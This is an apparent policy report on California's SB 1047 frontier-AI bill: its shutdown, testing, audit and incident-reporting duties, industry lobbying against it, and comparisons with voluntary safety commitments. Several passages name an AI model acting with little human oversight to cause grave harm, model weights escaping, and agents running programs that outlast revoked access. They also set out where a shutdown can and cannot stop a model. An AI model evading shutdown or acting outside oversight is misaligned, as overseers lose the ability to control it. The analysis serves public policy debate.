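# Would AI developers have accepted binding shutdown and safeguard rules? Company responses, lobbying and theories of regulatory capture

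## What would the rules have required, and what would count as accepting them?

Senate Bill 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill written by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco. It would have required frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, to be able to switch off their largest models. They would also have had to test those models, write and follow a safety plan, hire outside auditors, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

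People still disagree about whether the companies would have accepted such rules. Some of that disagreement is about what the rules were, because the text changed many times in seven months and the final version was narrower than many people arguing about it assumed.

### The models and the harms

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to "covered models". Until 2027, a model was covered if its training used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and that computing power cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A company that fine-tuned an existing covered model, meaning trained it further, became the developer of a new covered model only if the extra training used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could change the operation thresholds every year, but the dollar thresholds could change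 only with inflation unless the legislature amended the law.

No model then on the market met these thresholds. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a June analysis, estimated that 10²⁶ operations was roughly ten times the computing power used to train any existing model. Legislators added the cost threshold later. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the March version covered any model above 10²⁶ operations and any model that could match one on common benchmarks, regardless of what it cost to build.

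The duties concerned "critical harm", which covered mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also covered losses of that size from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. Other harms of comparable severity also counted. The model had to cause the harm or "materially enable" it, and harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count.

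### Duties before training

Before starting to train a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft and tampering, including by well-resourced attackers, and have "the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown". A full shutdown meant stopping the model's training and stopping the operation of the model and all its derivatives wherever the developer controlled them. Derivatives included unmodified copies and copies with modest changes.

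The final definition of a shutdown covered only copies of a model "controlled" by the developer. It therefore excluded copies on other people's machines, which are common with open-weight models because their developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to run. Earlier drafts were less clear, and the California Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, had complained that developers might be held responsible for downstream uses they could not control. In June the Assembly committee rewrote the definition so that a developer could build the shutdown capability into the hardware that trained or ran the model, rather than into the model itself.

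However, the shutdown duty came to apply to more developers. Under the March version, a developer could avoid what the Senate Judiciary Committee called the "kill switch" requirement by certifying before training that its model would have no hazardous capability. The Chamber called a later form of this exemption a catch-22 because a developer had to vouch for a model that did not yet exist. The Assembly committee removed the exemption, so every developer of a covered model then needed a way to shut it down.

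The developer would have decided, in the first instance, when to use that capability. It would have had to describe in its safety plan the conditions under which it would shut a model down, and to consider whether a sudden stop might disrupt critical infrastructure. No state official could have shut a model down directly. Earlier versions of the bill had expressly allowed a court to order a full shutdown or the deletion of a model. The August amendments removed that language, according to *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* by Nathan Calvin, a lawyer for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. A court could still have issued an injunction on the ordinary grounds.

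The scheme centred on a safety plan, or "safety and security protocol". The plan had to set out how the developer would test for critical harm, how the tests accounted for later modification of the model, and what safeguards would follow. Its requirements had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had met them. The developer had to put senior staff in charge of compliance, review the plan every year, publish a redacted copy, and give the state Attorney General the full version on request.

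### Duties at release and afterwards

Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm and record its tests in enough detail for third parties to repeat them. It also had to take reasonable care over safeguards. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model and could use it in-house only for training, evaluation or legal compliance.

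Under an earlier draft, developers had to "refrain" from release. The Assembly committee thought this arguably required only their best efforts, and changed it to a prohibition. Even so, California would not have licensed models. Developers would have judged the risk themselves, and the Attorney General could have challenged their judgement in court.

From January 2026, a developer would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the report. The June draft was stricter and, from 2028, would have barred release without a certificate from an accredited auditor. In the final text, the audit checked compliance but was no longer a condition of release.

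A senior officer would have had to sign an annual statement of compliance, and the company would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the Attorney General. Reportable incidents included theft or escape of a model's weights, critical failure of its controls, and autonomous behaviour that no user had asked for, but only if the incident demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

Employees were protected if they told the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner that a developer was breaking these rules. They were also protected if they reported a reasonable belief that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the employer had broken no law. Contractors, unpaid safety advisers and corporate officers counted as employees for this purpose. Developers also had to run an anonymous internal channel for complaints.

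The bill also covered companies that rent out computing power. It defined a computing cluster as networked machines with a theoretical capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations a second, which at full speed would take about twelve days to reach the 10²⁶ threshold. When a customer used enough capacity to train a covered model, the operator had to establish who the customer was and how it paid, assess whether it meant to train such a model, and keep the records for seven years. The operator also had to be able to shut down the resources the customer was using, so both it and the developer would have been able to shut down a frontier model in a rented data centre.

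### Penalties

Only the Attorney General could sue under the bill's penalty provisions. A developer faced a civil penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and up to 30 percent for later ones. For a model at the $100 million floor, the maximums were $10 million and $30 million. These penalties applied only where a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. Without such harm or threat, the Attorney General could still ask a court to order compliance. The bill also allowed damages, including punitive damages. Cluster operators faced fines of at most $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for each later one.

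The legal standard was "reasonable care", the ordinary test in negligence law. According to Calvin, this replaced "reasonable assurance" in August because models can behave in ways nobody foresaw. Courts could compare the quality of a developer's safety plan with that of plans from companies with similar models, so industry practice would have helped set the level of care required.

### The proposed regulator

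The proposed regulator changed as the bill advanced. In March Wiener proposed a Frontier Model Division within the state's Department of Technology. It would have reviewed developers' certifications, issued safety standards, accredited outside assessors and advised the Attorney General on violations. In June the Assembly committee moved the Division to the Government Operations Agency and gave it power over the thresholds. Because the Division could now decide both whom the law covered and how strictly to apply it, the committee placed a five-member Board of Frontier Models above it. In August Wiener removed the Division from the bill in response to complaints about institutional overhead. He left its main powers with the Government Operations Agency and enlarged the Board to nine members.

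The governor would have chosen five of the Board's nine members, subject to Senate confirmation: one from the open-source community, one from the AI industry, and one expert each in weapons of mass destruction, AI safety and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The Speaker of the Assembly would have chosen two academics, and the Senate Rules Committee two other members. No member could have a financial interest in a company the Board regulated, which would have made the industry seat awkward to fill. Members were not supposed to take instructions from anyone, but whoever appointed them could dismiss them at will.

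The Board's main power would have been to approve or block measures from the Government Operations Agency, which would have updated the computing thresholds, written binding rules for auditors and issued safety guidance. The Board could not have licensed a model, fined a company or ordered a shutdown. Newsom described it as a body "to oversee the development of these models", which suggests a broader role than the bill gave it.

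A board that sets thresholds and audit rules is an obvious target for influence by the companies it regulates. This can lead to regulatory capture, in which officials make or apply rules to serve the regulated industry, or another special interest, at the public's expense. Officials can make rules that keep competitors out (entry-barrier capture), or they can weaken, delay or fail to enforce the rules that bind the industry (corrosive capture).

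### From introduction to veto

Wiener introduced the bill on 7 February 2024. BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*, a copy of the official history, lists ten amended versions between March and August. The Senate passed the bill on 21 May by 32 votes to 1. The California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024) records a vote of 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate agreed to the Assembly's changes the next day by 30 to 9. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected chiefly to how the bill chose its targets. He argued that thresholds of cost and computing power could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. He added that the bill took no account of whether a system worked in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data, and so applied stringent standards to even the basic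 functions of a large system. He wanted a framework based on empirical analysis of where AI was heading. He rejected the view that there was no problem to solve, and said that California must adopt safety protocols with enforceable consequences.

Newsom did not mention the shutdown duty in his message, or discuss the audits or the release ban individually. The message is therefore poor evidence of whether those duties were workable, and because it gives the governor's views, it is no evidence of what developers would have tolerated. Newsom later convened a working group on frontier models, according to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of Wiener's next bill on the subject.

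### Four degrees of acceptance

A company can accept a rule to different degrees. The strongest is endorsement, where the company publicly asks lawmakers to enact the rule. A weaker degree is dropping its objections, perhaps after amendments, without asking for the law. The weakest is complying once the rule is law, whatever the company argued beforehand. A company that resists the rule through litigation, relocation or evasion has not accepted it.

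These degrees of acceptance don't always occur together. A company can lobby against a bill for months and still obey it once it takes effect, so lobbying does not show that the company would have defied the rule. SB 1047 also combined several provisions. A developer might have accepted the shutdown duty but opposed the bill over punitive damages, so opposition to the bill does not by itself show opposition to the shutdown duty.

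Whether developers would have accepted the rules is a counterfactual question. Companies took positions on SB 1047 before it was vetoed, so the record partly shows who would have endorsed or opposed it. Any view about whether they would have complied or resisted is an inference, because the bill never became law. The answer also depends on whether a developer was comparing SB 1047 with no law at all or with a stricter federal statute. And if the Assembly committee was right about the size of existing models in June 2024, companies were guessing at the cost of rules for models they had not yet built.

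### How much weight each kind of evidence deserves

Public statements deserve the least weight, because they commit a company to little. Both sides of the debate over the bill cited the voluntary promises that leading developers had made. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office on the bill's passage, described it as codifying commitments that the largest companies had already made. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), sent to legislators on behalf of a coalition of business groups, pointed to members' voluntary commitments to the White House and urged a vote against the bill. A voluntary promise shows what a company thinks it can do, but it is little evidence of whether the company would accept the same duty with penalties attached. After the veto, Wiener's office said that nobody can enforce such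 commitments. A trade group's letter is even weaker evidence about any one developer, since the group's members may disagree.

Requests for amendments are more informative, because the company has to name the clause it objects to, and legislators can test the objection by granting the request. The Chamber complained that the shutdown duty might reach copies outside a developer's control, and the Assembly committee narrowed the definition in June. By late August the Chamber was telling legislators that no amount of fine-tuning could fix the bill. This suggests that the wording of the shutdown clause was not what kept the Chamber opposed. The inference is not certain, because the Chamber had also wanted liability to rest with the user who intended harm, and the final bill still held developers responsible for harms that their models materially enabled.

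Spending on lobbying and campaigns is better evidence of what a company sincerely wants, because the company is spending money to get it. But the total shows how much a company cares about an outcome and seldom which clause it cares about, and some of the money may go toward amending a bill rather than defeating it.

The best evidence is how companies behave under comparable laws, where they have to comply with a duty or be seen to avoid it. This evidence is only useful to the extent that the laws are alike. Publishing a safety plan under a disclosure statute, for example, is no evidence of whether a developer would accept a shutdown duty. Legislators also tend to pass what survives lobbying, so the laws available for comparison probably over-represent duties that developers already found tolerable.

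## How did developers respond to California's SB 1047?

Most of the companies that SB 1047 would have bound either opposed it or let their trade groups oppose it, but few of them objected to the shutdown requirement. OpenAI objected to a state writing the rules. Anthropic objected mainly to penalties before any harm had occurred, and came to favor the bill, with reservations, after Wiener amended it. Complaints about "kill switches" came mostly from investors, trade associations and supporters of open-weight models.

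### OpenAI

OpenAI took no public position until mid-August, when a spokeswoman criticised the bill in the *New York Times*, according to *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (Lovely, 2024). On 21 August its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener to oppose the bill.

Kwon mainly argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models. OpenAI (2024) argued that weapons of mass destruction are a matter of national security, and that federal bodies such as the National Security Council and the US AI Safety Institute are better placed to manage the risk. It said that states competing for the few available experts would spread them too thin. OpenAI therefore objected to giving enforcement to California's Attorney General and the new Board of Frontier Models. It also wanted to avoid a patchwork of state laws.

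As an alternative, OpenAI pointed to three bills it supported in Congress. OpenAI said one would give the AI Safety Institute congressional backing, another would widen access to AI research resources, and the third would strengthen AI education. None of those aims involves requiring developers to test their models or be able to shut them down, so OpenAI's preference for federal law was not an offer to accept SB 1047's duties from Congress. It thought states should stick to issues such as bias in hiring, deepfakes and building data centres.

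Kwon did not mention the shutdown duty, the audits, the release ban or liability. According to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024), Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill" and had acknowledged that developers could implement it. Wiener slightly overstated this. Kwon did criticise the choice of enforcers, and he never wrote that OpenAI could implement the bill, though he didn't claim that it couldn't. OpenAI openly opposed the bill, but Kwon did not indicate whether it would have complied.

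### Anthropic

Anthropic gave legislators a detailed list of amendments. On 23 July its state and local policy lead, Hank Dempsey, told the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee that the company did not support the bill as it stood, but would if Wiener made all the amendments. If he made only some, the company might or might not support the bill.

Anthropic (2024) wanted to keep what it called the bill's "safety core", the idea that each large developer should have a safety plan, be honest with the public about it, and have an incentive to make it work. But it wanted to remove most of the state's power to penalise a company before any harm occurred. Anthropic had spent months drafting its own safety policy and still found many ambiguities when it first applied the policy to a product, so it doubted that a state agency would know which safeguards worked.

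It proposed that developers choose their own safeguards and share liability if a defect in their plan contributed to a catastrophe, even if someone else had misused the model. Dempsey argued that a laptop maker cannot realistically stop a terrorist from using a laptop, but a developer can in principle train an AI system to avoid destructive behaviour. This was a large concession, because the trade groups wanted above all to avoid liability for other people's misuse.

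Wiener granted some of Anthropic's requests and refused others:

| Anthropic's request in July | Did the final bill meet it? |
|---|---|
| No enforcement before harm, except over safety plans or an imminent catastrophe | Partly. Penalties needed harm or an imminent threat, but the Attorney General could seek an injunction earlier |
| Courts should consider the quality of a developer's safety plan when judging reasonable care | Yes |
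| No Frontier Model Division | Partly. The Division went, but the Government Operations Agency took over its main powers |
| No perjury or other criminal penalties | Yes, on perjury |
| No court-ordered deletion of a model | Mostly. The express power to order a shutdown or deletion went, but ordinary injunctions remained |
| Developers should publish a redacted plan instead of filing it with the state | Mostly. The Attorney General could still ask for the full plan |
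| A fine-tuned model should count as new only above $10 million or 10 percent of the original cost, whichever is greater | Partly. The bill used $10 million and a computing threshold |
| No customer checks by operators of computing clusters | No |
| Narrower whistleblower protection, without contractors | No |
| 15 days to report a safety incident | No. The limit stayed at 72 hours |
| No catch-all category of critical harm | No |

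Wiener conceded most on penalties and the new agency, and least on rules that would have given the state information, such as incident reporting and whistleblower protections. Dempsey had also asked him to drop a rule on uniform prices for computing power and models, and Anthropic did not list that rule among its remaining complaints in August.

The shutdown duty does not appear on Anthropic's list, but this does not necessarily mean Anthropic accepted it, since its other proposals would have made the duty hard to enforce. Before any harm, the state could have acted only if a developer had no plan, ignored it or lied about it, or if catastrophe was imminent. A developer that could not shut down its model would have been fairly safe from the state unless its own plan had promised that it could. Anthropic did object to letting courts order a model's deletion, since that could destroy something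 that had taken enormous time and money to build. It suggested "full securing" instead, which meant deleting all but a few closely guarded copies.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom on 21 August, the same day Kwon wrote to Wiener. He described the amended bill as roughly halfway between the original and the version Anthropic had proposed. Anthropic (2024) said in the letter that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain of this, and that companies like itself could probably manage the compliance burden.

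Amodei still worried about injunctions issued before any harm had occurred and about the Government Operations Agency's power to set binding rules for auditors, which might draw audits away from the most serious risks. He thought the burdens would be manageable if officials used judgement. He also blamed the bill's supporters for much of the opposition, saying they had underrated the drawbacks of burdensome rules until very late. He never quite wrote that Anthropic supported the bill, so his letter counts as dropping opposition and leaning towards endorsement.

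Some people thought Anthropic had asked for too much. Lovely cites a report in Vox that safety groups were disappointed, and quotes a researcher at a leading AI company who said their safety colleagues were "annoyed with the Anthropic letter". Wiener was reluctant to give up enforcement before harm occurred, and he kept part of it.

### Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

According to Korte and Gardiner's *Big Tech and the little guy* (2024), Google and Meta mostly let trade groups speak for them until June. That month, Google's head of AI policy, Alice Friend, told Assembly members and Newsom's administration that the bill would undercut innovation without doing much about known risks. In a letter quoted in The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024), Google also claimed that California would become one of the world's "least favorable jurisdictions" for AI.

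An Assembly Judiciary Committee analysis listed Google as opposed unless amended, according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. This implies that Google would have dropped its opposition to some version of the bill, but its criticisms were too general to show which one.

Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, argued in June that the bill would make developers liable for scenarios they were not equipped to prevent. He thought this would discourage companies from releasing open models and could leave the market with only a handful. He also complained that there were no agreed benchmarks for the safety tests, though he noted that companies and governments were already working on them. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* quotes him describing the requirement as "a mandate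 to meet standards that don't exist". Wiener answered that the bill did not cover startups or ban open sourcing.

Meta had particular reason to worry about liability because it publishes its Llama models, which users had downloaded more than 300 million times, according to The Markup. The final bill's shutdown duty did not cover these downloaded copies, but its liability rules still did, so Wiener had not met Meta's main objection. The Judiciary Committee analysis recorded Meta as having only "concerns", but Lovely counted it among the bill's strongest critics.

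A Microsoft lobbyist told Lovely that the company was officially neutral but preferred a national law. But Transformer found that every major developer, including Microsoft, either lobbied against the bill or belonged to a group that did. Transformer acknowledges that membership is weak evidence of a company's own position. Anthropic, for example, belonged to TechNet, which asked Newsom to veto the bill two weeks after Amodei's letter.

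Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, wrote on X in late August that California should probably pass the bill. This was stronger support than Amodei gave, but Musk did not discuss the bill's clauses.

### Investors and trade groups

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz ran one of the most visible campaigns against the bill, including a website with a form letter for voters to send to their representatives. Its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, set out the firm's case to Wiener on 2 August. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) argued that the bill would affect startups because it covered fine-tuned models regardless of their cost, and because many startups had already raised more than $100 million. The firm objected to new civil liability, the perjury clause and the Attorney General's power to seek a shutdown. It predicted that compliance costs would favour large companies that could afford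 more lawyers.

The point about fine-tuning was fair in early August, and Wiener addressed it by adding the $10 million threshold. The point about fundraising was weaker because the bill counted the cost of the computing power used to train one model, which is a much higher bar than raising the same sum from investors.

Y Combinator, which funds and trains startups, organised a letter claiming that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". More than 140 companies signed it, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. The Markup traced the claim to a clause that made it perjury to lie to the state about a model's tests. The clause did not cover failing to foresee misuse, and Wiener called the claim "categorically false". Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz presented themselves as defenders of small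 companies, but Transformer points out that both owned stakes in OpenAI.

Trade groups concentrated on liability. On behalf of 14 organisations, including TechNet and the National Venture Capital Association, the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked Newsom on 6 September to veto the bill. It compared the bill to making engine designers guarantee that nobody would ever build a dangerous car around their engine. The comparison was overstated, because the final bill required reasonable care, not a guarantee. The Chamber also told Newsom that critical harm included automated phishing campaigns, but did not mention that a campaign would count only if it caused mass casualties or damage on the scale of $500 million.

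Two other groups, SIIA and CTA (2024), which represent software and consumer electronics companies, complained of "perpetually uncertain liability". NetChoice (2024), in a joint letter with several policy groups, dismissed the harms as "theoretical" and warned of compliance costs. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a youth group that co-sponsored the bill, told The Markup that liability was "alien to tech" and was what companies really feared. Gandhi was campaigning for the bill, but the trade groups' letters support his claim.

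The groups' objections also left little for a safety law to do. Such a law can make companies take precautions before a disaster or make them pay afterwards. Anthropic disliked most enforcement before a disaster but accepted liability afterwards. The Chamber rejected the bill's version of both. It said it would support "something similar" the following year, perhaps building on new federal safety standards, but did not say whether that would include a shutdown duty.

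### The argument about "kill switches"

The industry coalition listed "kill switches and full shutdown mandates" among its reasons for a veto, but said little about why it objected to them. The Chamber discussed the shutdown duty in the same paragraph as the customer checks required of cloud companies, and concluded that together they violated customers' privacy and security. Customers might well dislike having to identify themselves to a cloud provider, but the Chamber did not explain how a developer's ability to turn off its own model would invade their privacy.

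Supporters of open models had a more specific objection. In a May letter published by the SIIA (2024), a coalition complained that developers would have to build shutdown capabilities into their models and might be liable for uses beyond their control. The AI Alliance, a group promoting open AI development, made a similar complaint in *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*. If a developer had to be able to stop every copy of a model, it could not safely publish it.

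Wiener replied that the duty applied only to models within a developer's control. He told Lovely that he had never meant it to cover open-source models and had amended the bill to make this clear. Ramaswamy was not satisfied. He argued that the word "controlled" in the text then before the Assembly limited the duty only for derivatives of a model, so a developer might still have to shut down the original wherever it was. The final text applied the limit to both originals and derivatives.

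The amendments did not resolve Ramaswamy's two other objections. Developers needed the shutdown capability before training began, and he claimed that they could not know by then whether a model would be covered. This is hard to believe for a new model, because a company planning to spend $100 million on computing power should have a reasonable idea of how much it is buying.

He also warned that hackers could exploit a kill switch, much as they exploit backdoors in encryption. That is a serious worry about a mechanism inside a model, but it applies less to stopping the servers that run the model, which the bill had allowed since June. A developer would still have to protect the shutdown controls, but it has to protect those servers anyway.

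### Employees who supported the bill

Employees of Meta, OpenAI and Google signed a letter supporting SB 1047, according to Improve the News' *Employees at Meta, OpenAI, Google Sign Letter*. The researcher who told Lovely about the annoyance with Anthropic also said safety colleagues seemed "broadly supportive" of the bill.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI's governance team earlier that year, publicly supported SB 1047. He told The Markup that in 2022 Microsoft had released an early OpenAI model to a few thousand users in India without the approval that OpenAI's own rules required. He thought the bill would have prevented this or led an employee to report it promptly. He did not trust the company to follow its own procedures when a lot of money was at stake.

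These employees could not commit their companies to anything, and people who sign letters are probably not typical of the workforce. Their support is better evidence that the rules were feasible than that companies would have accepted them. Some of them worked on the systems in question and presumably would not have backed rules they thought impossible to follow.

### Who moved after the August amendments?

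After the August changes, Wiener said he had accepted "very reasonable amendments" and addressed the core concerns of Anthropic and many others (Zeff, 2024, *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*). If companies had opposed the bill because of the clauses he cut or softened, some should have dropped their opposition.

Anthropic is the only developer known to have softened its position on the bill after the amendments. There is no sign that Google or Meta did. OpenAI sent its letter of opposition six days after Wiener announced the changes, and no redrafting could have satisfied it, because it objected to California legislating at all. The Chamber conceded that Wiener had dealt with perjury but dismissed the changes as affecting only "the edges of the bill". The AI Alliance said that the concerns it had raised in May remained. On 12 September the NVCA (2024), the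 venture capital industry's trade body, also asked Newsom to veto the bill.

Some politicians also continued to object after the bill was amended. Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from Silicon Valley, and her colleagues asked for a veto on 15 August. Four days later, the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged that the amendments had added flexibility and clarity, but still found "substantial problems" with the bill's basic design.

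The detailed objections may still have been sincere. Meta and the trade groups complained mainly about liability for downstream harm, which Wiener had narrowed but not removed. However, the campaign for a veto continued even after he had addressed several of the investors' most dramatic complaints, including the threat of prison, so those complaints were probably not the reason for it.

### The threats to leave California

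OpenAI predicted that SB 1047 would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California. It also quoted Lofgren, who saw "a real risk" that companies would incorporate elsewhere or stop releasing models in the state. Kwon did not say that OpenAI would do either. Ramaswamy thought developers would probably build their products outside California, and he named Apple, HP and Tesla as companies that had moved their headquarters or built large sites in other states. The reports he cited date from 2020 and 2021, so they are evidence about the general cost of doing business in California, not AI regulation.

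Wiener called this a "tired argument" (Fortune, 2024) and said the bill would apply to any company serving Californians, wherever it was based. He told an audience at Y Combinator that technology companies had also opposed California's 2018 privacy law and warned that everyone would leave, which "did not happen".

Ramaswamy disputed Wiener's reading of the law. He argued that a developer could escape the bill by moving, because the bill did not require any link between a developer and California, and courts presume that state laws stop at the state border. If he was right, a company could have avoided the rules by training its models in Texas. The threat to leave is much less believable under Wiener's reading, because a company would have had to give up its customers in California, the world's fifth-largest economy, to avoid the rules.

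Ramaswamy also argued that the bill was unconstitutional because it would burden trade between the states. Lawyers are entitled to argue in the alternative, but this argument is in tension with the threat to leave California. The threat to leave is stronger if the bill applies only within the state, but a law limited in that way would burden other states less, which would weaken a lawsuit.

His best evidence was that Apple and Meta had recently said they would hold back some AI products in Europe because of its rules. Apple's complaint was about a competition law, so the parallel with SB 1047 is loose. But holding back a product is much cheaper than moving a company, and a developer that disliked SB 1047 could have delayed a model in California while still selling its older ones there.

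### Does opposition imply refusal?

Companies may oppose a bill to get a weaker law and then comply with that law. The 2018 privacy law fits this pattern if Wiener's account is right. Anthropic's two letters are a better example. In July the company did not support the bill, but a month later it thought compliance was feasible, even though Wiener had refused several of its requests. If Newsom had vetoed the bill in July, Anthropic would be remembered as a company that did not accept it.

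In the statements described here, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft did not threaten to break the law. Companies rarely announce such plans, so the lack of a threat is little evidence of what they would have done. Litigation was a more realistic form of resistance. Ramaswamy warned that constitutional challenges would "mire" the bill in the courts, and developers could have brought such a challenge while obeying the law. The shutdown duty would have been an odd target, at least for a company running its models on its own servers. Ramaswamy's constitutional argument was about the burden of the whole bill, and the developers' complaints were about liability and who should regulate them.

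## How far did the requirements go beyond what developers already did?

A company that runs a model on its own servers can already switch it off. SB 1047 would have required the company to be able to do this before training began, and to write down when it would do so. How much this would have added depended on where the model ran and who controlled the machines.

### Where someone can stop a model

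A training run is the easiest thing to stop. The developer's engineers or monitoring software can end it. Developers save copies of a model at intervals during training, so they can usually restart from the last copy and lose only the work done since. Customers can keep using older models in the meantime, though they may wait longer for the next one.

Stopping a hosted service is also technically simple, but because customers reach the model over the internet, any product they have built on it immediately stops working unless they have a substitute. The California bill required developers to weigh the risk to critical infrastructure, but not to warn customers or keep an older model ready. Developers also license models to cloud companies, which sell access on their own platforms. The bill covered copies "controlled by a developer" without defining control, so whether it covered those licensed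 copies might have depended on the contract.

Many developers also sell agents, models that act for a user through software tools such as a web browser or an email account. A developer can withdraw the tools it supplies, so that customers lose the automated work but keep the chatbot. The customer can also cancel any passwords or access keys it gave the agent, and an outside service can block the agent's account. But cancelling an agent's access does not stop a program it has already started on another machine.

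A cloud provider can cut off the machines a developer rents from it. SB 1047 required providers to be able to shut down whatever a large customer was using to train or operate models, but it did not specify who could request a shutdown and did not require the provider to comply. This ability would help if a developer lost control of its own systems, but the provider may not know which machines are running the dangerous model, so it might have to cut off the developer's other services as well. The duty also applied only when a customer was using enough computing power to train a covered model. Running a finished model takes much less, so someone running a downloaded copy on a few rented servers would usually have fallen outside the rule.

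The developer of an open-weight model can remove the download page and shut down its own copies, but it can't recall copies that other people have already downloaded, and those people can keep using the model.

### Why publishing weights made the rules harder to meet

Read literally, the shutdown duty was lighter for a company that published its weights, because most copies of its model would have been outside its control. The rest of the bill was more demanding for such a company, because it can't watch how people use its model and withdraw it if a problem appears that testing didn't find, as a company that hosts its model can. Its tests and safeguards therefore have to be good enough on the day of release.

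Those tests also have to allow for what other people might do to the model. Under the June draft, the original developer stayed responsible for a model until someone else fine-tuned it with nearly a third of the computing power needed to train the smallest covered model. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety through that much further training. It cited leaked and possibly unreliable figures suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens (short fragments of text). OpenAI had said that its models' behaviour starts to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples. The committee put that at about 200,000 tokens, which is about one 65-millionth of the figure for GPT-4's training.

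The August change to "reasonable care" eased this problem because developers no longer had to give anything like a guarantee. But a court could still have asked whether it was reasonable to publish a model that nobody could withdraw. That question mattered more to Meta than to OpenAI or Anthropic, which mainly host their models.

### What developers had already promised

In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to protect unreleased weights from theft, to report publicly on what their models could do, and to test new models before release, with outsiders doing some of the testing.

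A second set of commitments followed on 21 May 2024, the day the California Senate passed SB 1047. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) set out promises by leading AI companies, and other organisations signed later. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, the 16 original signatories agreed to publish safety frameworks, to define thresholds for "intolerable" risk, and not to develop or deploy models that exceeded those thresholds.

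Some companies already had such frameworks. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards the company would need at each level. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI.

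| Duty in SB 1047 | Nearest voluntary promise |
|---|---|
| Test for catastrophic risks before release | White House and Seoul commitments, company frameworks |
| Publish a safety plan and follow it | Seoul commitments, company frameworks |
| Protect weights from theft | White House commitments, company frameworks |
| Hold back a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Seoul commitments and Anthropic's original policy, both of which also covered development |
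| Be able to carry out a full shutdown | None in the White House or Seoul commitments |
| Hire an independent auditor every year | Partial: Anthropic promises a roughly annual outside review of whether it followed its main procedures |
| Report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours | None in the White House or Seoul commitments |
| Check the identity of large cloud customers | None in the White House or Seoul commitments |

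As written, some of the promises were stricter than SB 1047. The bill would have allowed a developer to keep training and evaluating a dangerous model, but the Seoul signatories promised not to develop such a model at all.

The bill went beyond what developers already did mainly by letting outsiders check their work. The blogger thezvi, in *Guide to SB 1047*, thought transparency was the main thing the bill added to existing law. The Assembly committee described the requirements as "not onerous", partly because the risk assessments resembled procedures that developers already claimed to follow.

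Developers may not have done everything they claimed. Four of them agreed at a summit at Bletchley Park in 2023 to let the UK's AI Safety Institute test models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not provided that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the Seoul commitments but told Tech Monitor that they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

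### Anthropic drops its pause pledge

Anthropic's original policy contained the best-known promise to stop training. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy as saying that Anthropic's system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's models outgrew its safeguards. Anthropic removed the pledge on 24 February 2026.

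Anthropic's pledge always had an exception. Williams and Freund found that the 2023 version let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a catastrophe. The second version broadened the exception, letting the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Many people still took the pledge as binding, and Williams and Freund say Anthropic failed to correct them.

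Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change:

- Its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But those tests did not show that the risk was high, and a longer laboratory trial had also given ambiguous results.
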